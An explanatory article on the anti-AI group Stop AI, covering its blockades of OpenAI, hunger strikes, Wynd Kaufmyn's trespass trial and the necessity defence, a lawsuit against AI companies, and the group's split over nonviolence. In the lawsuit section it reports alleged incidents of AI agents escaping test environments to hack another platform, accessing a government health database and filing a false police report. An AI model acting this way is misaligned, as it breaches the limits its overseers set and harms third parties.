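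Just Stop Oil also asked for less than Stop AI does. Oil companies could keep pumping from their existing fields, whereas Stop AI wants AI companies to destroy their main products. The victory may not last, because the Conservatives and Reform UK have promised to reverse the policy.

### The blockades and hunger strikes

Stop AI's organisers consulted *The Methods of Nonviolent Action* (1973), by the American political scientist Gene Sharp. It sorts 198 methods into protest and persuasion (such as marches), noncooperation (such as strikes and boycotts) and intervention (such as sit-ins and fasts). Sharp believed that the powerful depend on other people's cooperation and lose their power when people withdraw it.

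Stop AI has relied mostly on protest and intervention. Two methods in Sharp's catalogue, "nonviolent obstruction" and "seeking imprisonment", describe its blockades well. Noncooperation is closest to Sharp's theory, but Stop AI can hardly use it because its members do not work for AI companies. OpenAI's engineers could stop the company from building AGI by refusing to work on it, while outsiders can only obstruct them. Hall has suggested holding a global general strike before AI replaces so many workers that they lose their bargaining power.

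The main series of blockades began with a sit-in at the gate of OpenAI's San Francisco office, planned for noon on 21 October 2024. The organisers expected the police to arrest them. After each release they meant to block the gate again, until a court kept them in jail to await trial. At trial they planned to argue that they had acted to prevent a greater harm, and they hoped winning would leave them free to block AI companies' doors as often as they liked. They wanted OpenAI to stop its work and governments to ban AGI permanently. The blockades continued until February 2025. Police arrested several protesters, OpenAI continued its work, and the trial ended with a jail sentence in 2026.

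The group also held lawful protests, roughly once a month in 2025. On Friday 25 July, it protested outside OpenAI from 4:30 to 6:30 pm. In its press release, Stop AI called for the company to shut down and for a permanent ban on AGI, and said that it would protest "until our death". A two-hour protest put little pressure on OpenAI to shut down.

Reichstadter also tried a hunger strike. He ate his last meal on 31 August 2025 and the next day set up a folding chair outside the San Francisco headquarters of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. He lived on water, vitamins and electrolytes. The SF Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* lists his three demands: that Anthropic stop endangering lives by developing AI, that it use its resources to help halt the global race through international negotiations, and that Amodei explain what right he had to risk other people's lives. Reichstadter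 gave a security guard a letter asking Amodei for a meeting and said he would fast until he got one.

Two weeks later Anthropic had not publicly responded, and Reichstadter ended the fast after 30 days, apparently without the meeting. A hunger strike puts the most pressure on whoever is responsible for keeping the striker alive, such as a prison governor, and Anthropic had no such duty. According to Morgan, he had already left Stop AI before the strike began, so it was probably his own project. None of his three demands mentioned a permanent ban.

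The strike inspired others. Within days Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, began one outside Google DeepMind's office in London, and Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi stopped on the advice of two doctors after a fainting episode. In March 2026 he helped organise a march on the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which he described as the biggest AI safety protest in American history. Futurism reported that Reichstadter took part.

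Reichstadter returned to blockading on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Police arrested him and three others for blocking the company's front doors (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). A police lieutenant said the four would get a ticket and a court date and then be released. Members of Stop AI were there, but the crowd mainly called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. It included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026).

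### Can disruption help a cause?

Blockades attract attention, but they can also put people off. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff tested this in six experiments, published in 2020 as *The Activist's Dilemma*. In one, some participants read that members of a fictional animal rights group had marched peacefully, while others read that they had broken the law, for instance by breaking into an animal testing facility. Across the experiments, people supported a movement less when it used more extreme tactics, including blocking highways and vandalism.

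This is a problem for Stop AI, which wants 12 million people to join its protests. A blockade may make many people aware of the group but discourage most of them from joining.

The same blockade might help PauseAI, though. Social scientists call the influence of a movement's radical wing on support for its moderates the radical flank effect. Radicals might make moderates look reasonable, or they might discredit the whole movement. Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested the effect in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), using two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read the same description of a moderate group, along with a description of another group in the same movement that was either moderate or radical. People supported the moderate group more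 when the other group used radical tactics, because the moderate group seemed less radical by comparison and they identified with it more.

The researchers also tested radical tactics and a radical agenda separately, and only the tactics produced the effect. This suggests that Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban would do little to make PauseAI's conditional ban look more reasonable. Stop AI's blockades might do so, but the radical tactics in the experiments included property destruction and violence, and people may react less strongly to a sit-in.

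Markus Ostarek and colleagues looked for the effect outside the laboratory in a 2024 study in *Nature Sustainability*. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,415 British people before and after Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London, in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, and to support it more. Overall support for the group rose by two or three percentage points, to just over half. Support for climate policies did not clearly change.

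This is better evidence about real protests than an invented news story provides, but weaker evidence about causes, since something else in those weeks could have affected both awareness and support. British people also already knew Friends of the Earth well, whereas few Americans could name any AI protest group. Someone who has never heard of PauseAI cannot compare it favourably with Stop AI, and might conclude that people who worry about AI block doors. None of these studies was about AI, so they are only a rough guide to the effects of Stop AI's blockades.

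### Does "never" lead to blockades?

Stop AI's founders believed that a ban on AGI must be permanent, that AGI was probably very near, and that ordinary politics was too slow to stop it. Any of these beliefs might lead someone to sit down in front of OpenAI's door. Looking at people who held only some of them is one way to tell which beliefs lead to breaking the law.

| Who | Asks for a permanent ban? | Acts because AGI may be near? | What they did |
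|---|---|---|---|
| Stop AI's founders | Yes | Yes | Blocked OpenAI's entrances |
| Ellen | Yes | No | Helped organise the blockades |
| Yampolskiy | In effect | Expects AGI soon | Wrote papers and books |
| Trazzi | No | Yes | Hunger strike, then a march |
| Elliot Callender | No | Yes | Hunger strike |
| PauseAI | No | Yes | Lawful protests only |
| Sunrise Movement and QuitGPT | No | No | Occupied the lobby of OpenAI's Washington office building |
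| Stop Funding Billionaires | No | No | Blocked the entrance to Nasdaq |

Callender, who is 22, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026 and reached day ten on 2 December. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that he listed eight conditions, any one of which would end the strike. Anthropic could put a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products, or it could halt its AI research and training and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. He would also stop if a treaty to halt AI development were ratified, or if California or the federal government ordered a halt to recursive self-improvement.

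He would also stop if someone produced a credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions, or if he decided his time would be better spent on something else, such as improving human cognition. The last two conditions are that civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours or that his health declines past limits he has set. Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions about the protest, according to *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026).

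None of the eight conditions requires a permanent ban, and one of them is a research result. Trazzi asked for even less in 2025, when he wanted DeepMind to halt development if other companies did the same. Both men seriously risked their health for demands well short of a permanent ban.

However, a hunger strike on a public pavement is usually legal, so Callender and Trazzi show only that people will take drastic steps without asking for a permanent ban. Other protesters have broken the law without asking for such a ban. According to *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026), over 30 students spent two hours occupying the lobby of the building that houses OpenAI's Washington office on 10 August 2026, and police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry. The climate group Sunrise Movement and the anti-AI group QuitGPT organised the protest. One student organiser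 gave jobs, clean drinking water and the technology industry's money in elections as her reasons.

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, New York police arrested at least four people who had rushed to block the front door of the Nasdaq stock exchange building in Times Square. They worried that an AI crash would wipe out workers' pensions and objected to Anthropic's military work (Wilkins, 2026, *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO*), but they were not concerned with extinction or AGI.

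*Why aren't we engaging in direct action*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, made an early case for roadblocks and office occupations. It proposed them in support of the Future of Life Institute's call to pause the largest training runs for at least six months, so people can clearly favor Stop AI's tactics without wanting a permanent ban. Yampolskiy shares Stop AI's view that nobody can control a superintelligence and has predicted AGI by about 2027, but he has made his case mainly in writing and interviews.

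Stop AI's urgency comes more from its belief that AGI is near. In its proposal, the group says that being wrong would be acceptable if AGI takes longer than expected, but not if AGI arrives in a year or two and nobody has acted. It concludes that people must do everything possible now, short of violence. The argument has become stronger since Stop AI made it. Davis reports that in 2026 Anthropic told investors its technology had passed a threshold that called for precautions against recursive self-improvement.

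But acting too early can also hurt the campaign, because members who go to jail cannot organise and people may stop listening after repeated warnings that don't come true. The belief that AGI will arrive soon also fits poorly with a plan that requires 12 million protesters, though it could explain why the founders were drawn to a tactic that a handful of people could use immediately.

Not everyone who expects AGI soon breaks the law. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between how urgent the danger is, according to AI safety advocates, and how open those advocates are to drastic measures. PauseAI accepts that it may have little time but still forbids trespass. Ellen, by contrast, thought the idea of AGI within a year made no sense, yet he helped organise the blockades, partly because he believed OpenAI was already doing harm.

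A loss of faith in ordinary politics is more common among the people who broke the law. Stop AI says the government refuses to protect the public, and the students in Washington held signs accusing OpenAI of buying their senators. *The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement* describes how this can happen. Researchers and campaigners warn of the danger and are ignored. They turn to demonstrations, and when those also fail, some move on to sit-ins and blockades.

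This belief explains less than it seems to, because hardly anyone would risk arrest if they thought a letter to Congress would work. PauseAI is also trying to change politics from outside, whereas until recently most advocates worked within laboratories, governments and think tanks, as Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* argues that a visible, organised public changes what politicians can safely do. Stop AI agrees, but it also thinks lawful protest builds such a public too slowly and disruption would speed it up. That narrower belief explains the difference between the two groups' tactics better than "never" does. Reichstadter's experience probably mattered too, since he had used civil disobedience for other causes before he turned to AI.

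The demand for a permanent ban may affect how a protest ends more than whether it starts. Callender gave Anthropic a condition it could meet by relabeling its products, and said he would then take the same demand to OpenAI. Stop AI demanded that OpenAI close, which left the company no smaller concession to offer. The group could have set an easier condition for ending its blockades without giving up its demand for a permanent ban, much as Reichstadter did when he offered to end his fast in exchange for a meeting.

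## What happened when the OpenAI blockades came to court?

A San Francisco jury convicted Wynd Kaufmyn in June 2026 for her part in blocking OpenAI's front door, and a judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail. She was the first member of Stop AI to stand trial in the city. The group's organisers had wanted a trial since 2024 because they hoped a jury would agree that the danger from AI justified breaking the law. It is unclear whether the judge let the jurors consider that argument.

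### From the blockade to the trial

Prosecutors first brought charges over the 2024 protests. Stop AI announced that Kirchner and Reichstadter would go on trial on 6 January 2025 for blocking a road outside one OpenAI office and blocking the entrance to another on two other days. The group expected a delay, and the two men had still not been tried when they returned to OpenAI that February.

On Saturday 22 February 2025, Reichstadter padlocked a steel chain through the handles of the front door at OpenAI's headquarters. He had just told the crowd that they had "the right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to their lives, according to KQED. He, Kaufmyn and others then sat down in front of the door. The offices were closed for the weekend, so the blockade probably kept few people from working.

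OpenAI called the police. Officers told the protesters they were on private property but could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering With Business After Chaining Doors*. The protesters refused, so the police cited them and cut the chain.

Prosecutors charged Kaufmyn with four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse. The last charge applies to unlawful assemblies as well as riots, so it does not mean that anyone rioted. Kirchner and Reichstadter faced trespassing and other charges. All three readily admitted blocking the doors and said they were going to court to draw attention to their cause.

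In November 2025 a member of the defence team served Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. The defendants wanted him to testify about the dangers of the technology his company was building. His lawyers asked the court to throw the subpoena out. On 21 November Judge Maria Evangelista left that decision to the trial judge, and a judge quashed the subpoena in December.

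Police arrested Reichstadter outside OpenAI again on 4 December for allegedly violating an order that barred him from the premises. He had announced the protest on social media the day before. He was in jail without bond on 5 December, when his trial was due to begin. The court had already moved the trial date once, as Levy (2025) reported in *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, and now moved it again, to 29 January.

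The trial opened on 1 June 2026 with Kaufmyn as the only defendant. Kirchner had missed a hearing the previous November and disappeared. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that Reichstadter stood beside Kaufmyn on the steps of City Hall the morning the trial opened, but it does not explain why he was not on trial too.

### The necessity defence

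The necessity defence excuses some crimes that people commit to prevent something worse. A hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into an empty cabin to avoid freezing is a typical example. California's standard jury instruction requires the defendant to prove six things, each on the balance of probabilities:

1. The defendant acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil.
2. The defendant had no adequate legal alternative.
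3. The act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided.
4. The defendant actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm.
5. A reasonable person would have believed this too.
6. The defendant did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

The judge decides whether the jury can consider the necessity defence. If a defendant has too little evidence for one or more of its six requirements, the judge can refuse to instruct the jury on it, and the jurors then decide only whether the defendant committed the crime.

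Two of the six are fairly easy for Kaufmyn. She did not cause the race to build AGI. And a padlock on the door of a closed office is a small harm compared with human extinction, although chaining a door can endanger people inside if there is a fire. The other four are much harder.

### Was there an emergency?

A claim about a future technology is probably weakest on the emergency requirement. Nobody had built an AGI in February 2025. Kaufmyn told reporters that November that she saw a credible risk of human extinction "within the next one to three years". Even if she was right, one year is long enough to lobby, sue or vote.

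Anti-nuclear protesters lost on this point in *State v. Warshow*, a 1979 Vermont Supreme Court case. They had blocked the gate of the Vermont Yankee nuclear plant to stop workers from restarting it, because they feared an accident and radiation. The court upheld their convictions, holding that a danger must reasonably appear imminent and that long-range risks do not count. Pennsylvania's highest court ruled similarly in 1985 against people who had trespassed at the Shippingport nuclear plant. Both groups had a stronger case that they faced an emergency than Stop AI did, since the plants they feared already existed.

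Stop AI could reply that the emergency comes when people are about to lose the chance to prevent the harm, even if the harm itself comes later. If somebody lights a fuse that takes a year to burn, and nobody can put it out after today, the emergency is today. David Krueger, an AI researcher who runs the nonprofit Evitable, made a similar point on the day the trial opened, when he said AI companies had "put a gun to all of our heads".

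This is a good argument in principle, but the defendants would have to show that February 2025 was close to the last chance. Reichstadter compared the companies to people pushing everyone toward a cliff and said that "no one knows how close that edge is". That is a reason for caution, but by saying it he conceded that he could not show an emergency on that Saturday. The defendants cannot rely on later events, because the defence depends on what a reasonable person would have believed at the time.

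The argument for a permanent ban does not help the necessity defense either. In Stop AI's notice for the trial, Kaufmyn repeated the group's point that no experiment can show in advance that a superintelligence will stay safe forever. This would be as true if superintelligence were 200 years away, and nobody would call that an emergency. To plead necessity, the group had to argue that the danger was near, which someone who wanted only a pause could also have argued.

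The organisers seem to have anticipated the problem. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* promised that the defendants would testify about imminent harms, "not just extinction risk". Kaufmyn named several, including surveillance, lost jobs, suicides and Israel's use of AI in Gaza, when she spoke from jail to Democracy Now! in *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*. These harms are already happening, so they fit the word "emergency" better than extinction risk does, but it is harder to show that blocking OpenAI's door would prevent any of them.

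### Was there a lawful alternative?

The police offered the protesters a lawful alternative, which was to stand on the pavement a few feet away. If they wanted attention, they could have attracted nearly as much there. Stop AI would say that standing on the pavement does not stop anyone from building AGI, but the office was closed, so sitting in front of it did not stop anyone either.

In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court considered protesters who had disrupted a tax office in Arizona because they opposed American policy in El Salvador. It ruled that people who break one law to protest about something else can never use the necessity defence, partly because they can always ask Congress to change the policy. The ruling binds federal courts in California but not the state's own courts, where Kaufmyn stood trial. A prosecutor there could still use the same reasoning,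 because Stop AI wants Congress to pass a ban and Kaufmyn herself said after the trial that legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies".

Other courts have been more open to the necessity defense. George Taylor, a pastor, blocked a railway in Spokane to protest against trains carrying coal and oil. In 2021 the Washington Supreme Court ruled that he could argue necessity, and that a legal alternative does not count as available if a history of failed attempts shows that it does not work. Stop AI's members could point to years of open letters and expert warnings that had not slowed OpenAI. But the group was less than a year old when it began its blockades, and the campaign for a ban was also very new, so it would be hard to show that lawful protest had failed.

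### Could a locked door prevent extinction?

A defendant must reasonably believe that the act was necessary to prevent the harm. An expert witness can help show that it is reasonable to fear AI, but not that chaining a door would make anyone safer, and in this case police removed the chain the same day.

Kirchner told the crowd through a bullhorn that they would "try to prevent them from building that AGI system". Reichstadter later stressed the publicity, saying the blockades had "gotten attention around the world" and were the reason for Altman's subpoena. Publicity might well lead to a ban one day, but only by persuading other people to act, perhaps years later, whereas the hiker who breaks into a cabin gets warm at once.

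### How climate protesters have fared

Climate activists have used the defence more often in recent years, and a few have done well. The danger they cite is also gradual, but they can point to heat, floods and fires that are already killing people.

| Protest | Did the jury get to consider the defence? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Greenpeace activists who painted a chimney at Kingsnorth power station, England (2008 trial) | Yes, under an English law on protecting property | Acquitted |
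| Five people who blocked an oil train in Everett, Washington (2016 trial) | No. The judge heard the evidence, then withdrew the defence | Guilty of trespass, not guilty of obstructing a train |
| Ken Ward, who closed a valve on an oil pipeline in Washington (2017 trials) | No, but an appeals court ruled in 2019 that he should have been able to argue it | One jury could not agree; a second convicted him of burglary, and the appeals court overturned the conviction |
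| Activists who blocked railway tracks at an oil terminal in Portland, Oregon (2020 trial) | Yes | The jury could not agree, and prosecutors dropped the charges |

These cases are among the defence's best-known successes, and judges usually don't let juries hear it. But they suggest that jurors who do hear it can be sympathetic. The actions of Ward and the Kingsnorth activists were also more directly linked to the harm they opposed than Stop AI's were. Closing a pipeline valve, for example, stops the flow of oil.

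A jury's verdict does not bind any other court, so an acquittal would not have given Stop AI's organisers the freedom they hoped for to keep blocking doors. The police could still have cleared the doorway, OpenAI could have sued for damages, and the next jury could have convicted.

### What the jury heard

Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity. The defence called Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who compares AI development to Russian roulette. Kaufmyn said afterwards that Russell's testimony had made her expect a better verdict, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*.

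Russell's appearance suggests that Judge Michael Begert allowed at least some evidence about the danger of AI, though that danger has little to do with whether somebody trespassed. In Elon Musk's lawsuit that year over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had restricted what Russell could say. According to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*, she told Musk's lawyer that Russell could testify only to "the risks I've found credible". That jury had to decide who had betrayed OpenAI's founding purpose, which, unlike Kaufmyn's defence, does not depend on whether AI will kill everyone.

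Begert might still have withheld the necessity defence after hearing the evidence, as the judge in Everett did. Kaufmyn guessed before the trial that it would last about ten days if he allowed her to argue necessity and less if he did not. The San Francisco District Attorney announced the conviction on 9 June, so the trial took seven working days at most. This is weak evidence that he refused, since she was only guessing. But ynet wrote that the jury was not persuaded that her fear justified breaking the law, which implies that the jurors considered the question. Neither the District Attorney's release nor Gazetteer SF's reports settle whether he allowed the defence.

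The jury's reasons are also unknown. If Begert withheld the defence, the jurors had little choice but to convict, because Kaufmyn admitted what she had done. If he allowed it, they only had to find that she had failed to prove one of its six elements, and the offer of the pavement made that easy. They could have rejected her defence while agreeing with Russell about AI.

### The sentence

The jury found Kaufmyn guilty on all four counts. Mishaan said Begert later dismissed the count of interfering with a business "because of first amendment issues". The law on that offense exempts people exercising constitutional rights, which may be what she meant. Many later reports still listed that count among the convictions.

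Before the trial, Kaufmyn faced up to a year in jail and guessed she would get about 30 days. On 22 June she got a 14-day sentence, of which she would serve seven days because each day in jail earned her two days of credit. She also had to pay fines and fees or do 128 hours of community service, and to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She entered jail on 14 August.

Other protesters in the region have received longer sentences. That August, a San Francisco judge gave pro-Palestinian activists who had shut down the Golden Gate Bridge in 2024 30-day sentences, half of which they could serve through a work programme, according to KALW's *Pro-Palestine protestors get jail time for 2024 Golden Gate Bridge demonstration* (2026). They had disrupted far more people than Kaufmyn did. Fortune's *Gen Z activist gets jail time for liberating chickens from Perdue plant* (2025) reports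 that a court in nearby Sonoma County gave an animal welfare activist 90 days for taking four chickens from a poultry plant, but her convictions included a felony.

A week in jail may still have been harsh by San Francisco's standards. Bobbie Stein, a defence lawyer, argues in 48 Hills' *Jenkins sends a Trump-like message with bridge protester trial* that the city's prosecutors used to drop charges against peaceful protesters who did community service. She says some of the people arrested on the bridge got that deal, while those who went to trial got 30 days. Stein also campaigns on the issue, but her account fits Kaufmyn's case, in which prosecutors took a 15-month-old misdemeanour to a jury.

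Mishaan planned to challenge the stay-away order, but there is no public sign of an appeal against the conviction itself. The bridge protesters' lawyers, by contrast, announced an appeal straight away. Californians normally have 30 days to appeal a misdemeanour conviction, so Kaufmyn's time had probably run out before she went to jail. An appeal would have been Stop AI's best chance to get a ruling on necessity that other courts had to follow.

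It is also unclear what happened to the charges against Reichstadter, as no outcome has been reported for either the OpenAI blockades or the alleged breach of the court order. He was out of jail by February 2026, when Morgan interviewed him, and was free to join the blockade of Anthropic that November.

### Two readings of the conviction

Brooke Jenkins, the District Attorney, said the verdict rejected "the notion that protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". Her office's account of the trial does not mention anyone being hurt or in danger, and OpenAI's offices were closed, so "public safety" seems an exaggeration. Her case is stronger on property. The police let the protest continue and asked only that it move off OpenAI's land, so it is hard to argue that the state was trying to silence Kaufmyn's views.

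Kaufmyn's supporters see her as a peaceful woman of 69 whom the courts jailed for giving a warning. The Human Rights Research Center condemned the sentence, and Khan (2026), in *AI Safety Protester Jailed as Political Pressure and Public Backlash Over AI*, reports that some have called her the "Rosa Parks of AI Risk". She had said she was willing to go to prison to "sound the alarm", according to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026).

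Her jailing drew much more press coverage than the trial. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet to answer the group's invitation to its press conference on the day the trial opened. When she went to jail ten weeks later, outlets in Britain and Israel covered it, and Democracy Now! broadcast her voice from the county jail across the United States. Most of them described her as the first person jailed for protesting against AI, although Reichstadter had been in jail the previous December while awaiting trial. The coverage doesn't show that people agreed with the group, and nothing suggests that OpenAI changed its plans.

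The comparison with Parks is weaker than Kaufmyn's supporters think. Parks broke the segregation law she was protesting, whereas Kaufmyn does not object to trespass laws. Segregation on Montgomery's buses also ended because four other Black women brought a civil lawsuit while a boycott kept up the pressure, not because of Parks's criminal case.

### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which brought the issue to court without a blockade, argues that the companies "must be stopped" because they know they cannot control what they are building.

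Like Kaufmyn, the nonprofits rely on statements by the companies' leaders, including Altman's 2015 remark that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". They also cite a filing in which Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

These statements are more useful in a civil suit. Courts generally let one side use the other side's own statements as evidence that they are true. OpenAI was not a party to Kaufmyn's trial, so her lawyer could probably have used Altman's old remarks to show why she was afraid, but not to prove that he was right. His testimony was therefore valuable to her, but she lost it when the judge quashed the subpoena. If the civil case survives its early stages, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents and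 question executives under oath.

The plaintiffs also have an easier task than proving an emergency, because courts grant injunctions to prevent future harm. And they can cite harm that has happened since Kaufmyn sat down in front of the door. According to the complaint, hundreds of AI agents escaped their test environments at OpenAI in July 2026 and hacked into another company's platform, and OpenAI did not notice for days. The complaint also lists an AI agent that gained access to an Australian government health database and another that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

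The suit may well fail. Lawyers doubt that anyone can sue to prevent an AI catastrophe, according to Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*. California's unfair competition law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. The state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by showing it spent its own resources countering the practice it is suing over. That ruling should help the nonprofits, but they still have to persuade a judge to shut down much of an industry that Congress has chosen not to ban. A judge might prefer a narrower order, such as stricter containment during testing.

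Even a complete victory would not give Stop AI the ban it wants. A California court can change or lift an injunction, including a "permanent" one, when the facts change. The complaint says there is no reliable method to control these systems today. If somebody found one, the companies could ask the court to let them resume.

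## How did Stop AI come apart over nonviolence in 2025?

By the time Kaufmyn stood trial, Stop AI had lost both its founders. One, Kirchner, had allegedly punched the group's new leader in November 2025 and said he was done with nonviolence. Stop AI had promised in writing never to turn violent, mainly on the grounds that violence doesn't work.

### The pledge and its reasons

Stop AI wrote in its proposal, "We will never turn violent," and said it would condemn anyone who did. Ellen wrote in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* that the organisers would refuse to work with activists who had other plans.

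Stop AI's reasons for nonviolence were practical. It cited Chenoweth's finding that nonviolent campaigns had succeeded about twice as often as violent ones. It admitted that peaceful civil disobedience "may not work either", but thought it worth trying if everyone was going to die otherwise. PauseAI's *Protesters Code of Conduct*, which volunteers sign up to, also gives a practical reason, that violence is the quickest way to undermine their message.

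Some activists adopt nonviolence as a strategy because they expect violence to work less well than the alternatives. Others, like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, hold it as a principle and think that attacking people is wrong even when it would work. Both behave alike until they decide that peaceful protest is failing. Those who hold nonviolence as a principle can then change tactics, carry on or give up, while those who hold it only as a strategy may also consider violence.

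Even if sit-ins fail, that does not show that violence would do better. By Chenoweth's figures it would probably do worse, so a disappointed strategist should look for a better peaceful tactic. Someone who believes extinction is coming may find this reasoning hard to accept. Even a one-in-a-million risk of extinction amounts to thousands of expected deaths, so they might conclude that an attack was justified if it reduced the risk slightly. But an attack is much more likely to raise the risk, since violence turns the public against a movement, and nobody can estimate such small effects. A frightened person might count only the lives an attack could save, whereas a principle of nonviolence does not depend on anyone calculating correctly.

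Some of the group's language made the strain worse. Stop AI wrote in its proposal that its members' criminal records would not matter "if we're all dead". That reasoning applies equally to the penalties for assault and for trespass. At a protest that KALW recorded in the autumn of 2025, Kirchner said that anyone found guilty of trying to build superintelligence should be tried for the attempted murder of everybody on Earth. In Stop AI's notice for a press conference that November, he said that letting OpenAI continue its work would be like letting someone murder people he loved. Techdirt reports that the group's X account called Oliver Habryka, who runs the company behind LessWrong, a "pro-extinction murderer".

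Most people believe they may use force to stop a murder if nothing else will. An activist who took this language literally would need a better reason to stay peaceful than a table of success rates. The proposal mentions no such reason, although there are good ones. For example, AI developers do not intend to kill anyone, and many think they are making the technology safer.

### What happened in November 2025

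The members elected Hall as leader on 28 October. He and some others wanted a less gloomy message than Kirchner did, and Hall later said he thought this had made Kirchner feel betrayed. The house was already tense, and Hall told KALW that month that stress caused some of the arguments there and that some members lost hope.

Nearly everything known about the next few weeks comes from Hall, Kaufmyn and the group's statements. No court has heard evidence about the alleged assault or threats, and reporters who tried to get Kirchner's side could not reach him.

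On Sunday 16 November, the organisers met to plan a demonstration and disagreed about its wording. According to Hall and Kaufmyn, Kirchner walked out and said he would go ahead with his own idea alone. Hall says Kirchner confronted him that evening and demanded access to the group's money. Hall refused because he worried about how Kirchner might use it, and Kirchner allegedly punched him several times in the head. Kaufmyn did not see this, but she went with Hall to the hospital, where staff examined him for a concussion. SFGATE's *Bay Area tech activist's dramatic disappearance leads to grueling search* reports that the organisers had also been arguing over who controlled the group's social media accounts.

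Hall says Kirchner apologised the next morning but was exasperated by the movement's slow progress. He reportedly told Hall that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Members called the San Francisco police that day to say they were worried about what he might do, but nothing came of the call.

The accounts differ on the order of events. Stop AI said in its public statement that it met Kirchner later on the day of the assault and that he accepted responsibility then. Morgan reports the remark about nonviolence before the apology, while Hall puts both on the Monday morning. If Hall is right, Kirchner's remark was more than something he shouted during a fight. But Hall is the only source for it, and nobody has said publicly that Kirchner described a plan to hurt anyone at an AI company.

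The group dealt with the matter privately for the next few days and was in contact with Kirchner until Thursday evening. Just before 4 am on Friday 21 November, he posted on X that he was no longer part of Stop AI. He then missed a court hearing over the blockades, and the judge issued a warrant for his arrest. Members went to his home in West Oakland and found it unlocked and empty. They warned the police and the security teams of the big AI companies.

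Just before 11 am, somebody called 911 about a man allegedly making threats near OpenAI's offices, WIRED reported. That afternoon, OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay inside. It advised them to take off their badges when they left and to avoid clothes with the company's logo. A member of its communications team wrote on the company's Slack that the man had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees".

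It is unclear how specific the threat was. According to Goldman, callers told the police that Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices to "murder people". WIRED heard a recording of police radio in which somebody alleged that he might have bought weapons. But Stop AI said the next day that it knew of no specific threat, and that while it was still in touch with him it had not believed he had a weapon or could get one. Morgan reports that a Stop AI member made one of the calls out of caution. The threat may therefore have been exaggerated as reports passed from worried colleagues to the police and then to OpenAI, though another caller may have known something that the group did not.

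Hall told SFGATE in December that he had been searching for Kirchner for two and a half weeks. Gazetteer SF reported that when Kaufmyn's trial opened on 1 June 2026, nobody in Stop AI had seen Kirchner since he disappeared. Kaufmyn turned to the livestream camera that morning and asked Kirchner to get in touch.

### "We will NEVER pause"

In its statement of 22 November, Stop AI said that it had expelled Kirchner and disavowed his actions "in the strongest possible terms". This kept its proposal's promise to condemn any member who turned violent. Even City Journal, a conservative magazine that accused the group of supplying a moral rationale for violence, gave it credit for going to the police.

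At the end of the statement, the group told Kirchner that it cared about him and that, as far as it knew, he had not "crossed a line you can't come back from". The statement's last words were "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win."

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum called that ending "really inappropriate", saying that hundreds of people had reason to fear that day that Kirchner, the group's co-founder, might hurt them. The commenter added that he had to stop working on AI issues, whatever line Stop AI thought he had not yet crossed. Another reader replied that the group presumably meant he had not yet harmed anyone.

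The slogan was a poor choice. According to Hall, Kirchner had lost patience with peaceful protest because it was too slow, and a promise never to pause did nothing to calm him. It also read like a jab at PauseAI on a day when the news was about threats to people's lives. The rest of the message is easier to defend. Someone who thinks he has ruined his life may feel he has nothing to lose, so it made sense to tell Kirchner that he could still come back. The group could have said this while making clear that he would never organise for it again.

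### What the group changed

Hall had already wanted a more hopeful message, and after November the group adopted one. He told *The Daily Californian*, in a remark Morgan quotes, that people who get too scared "just kind of shut down". He wanted to persuade them that a different future was still possible.

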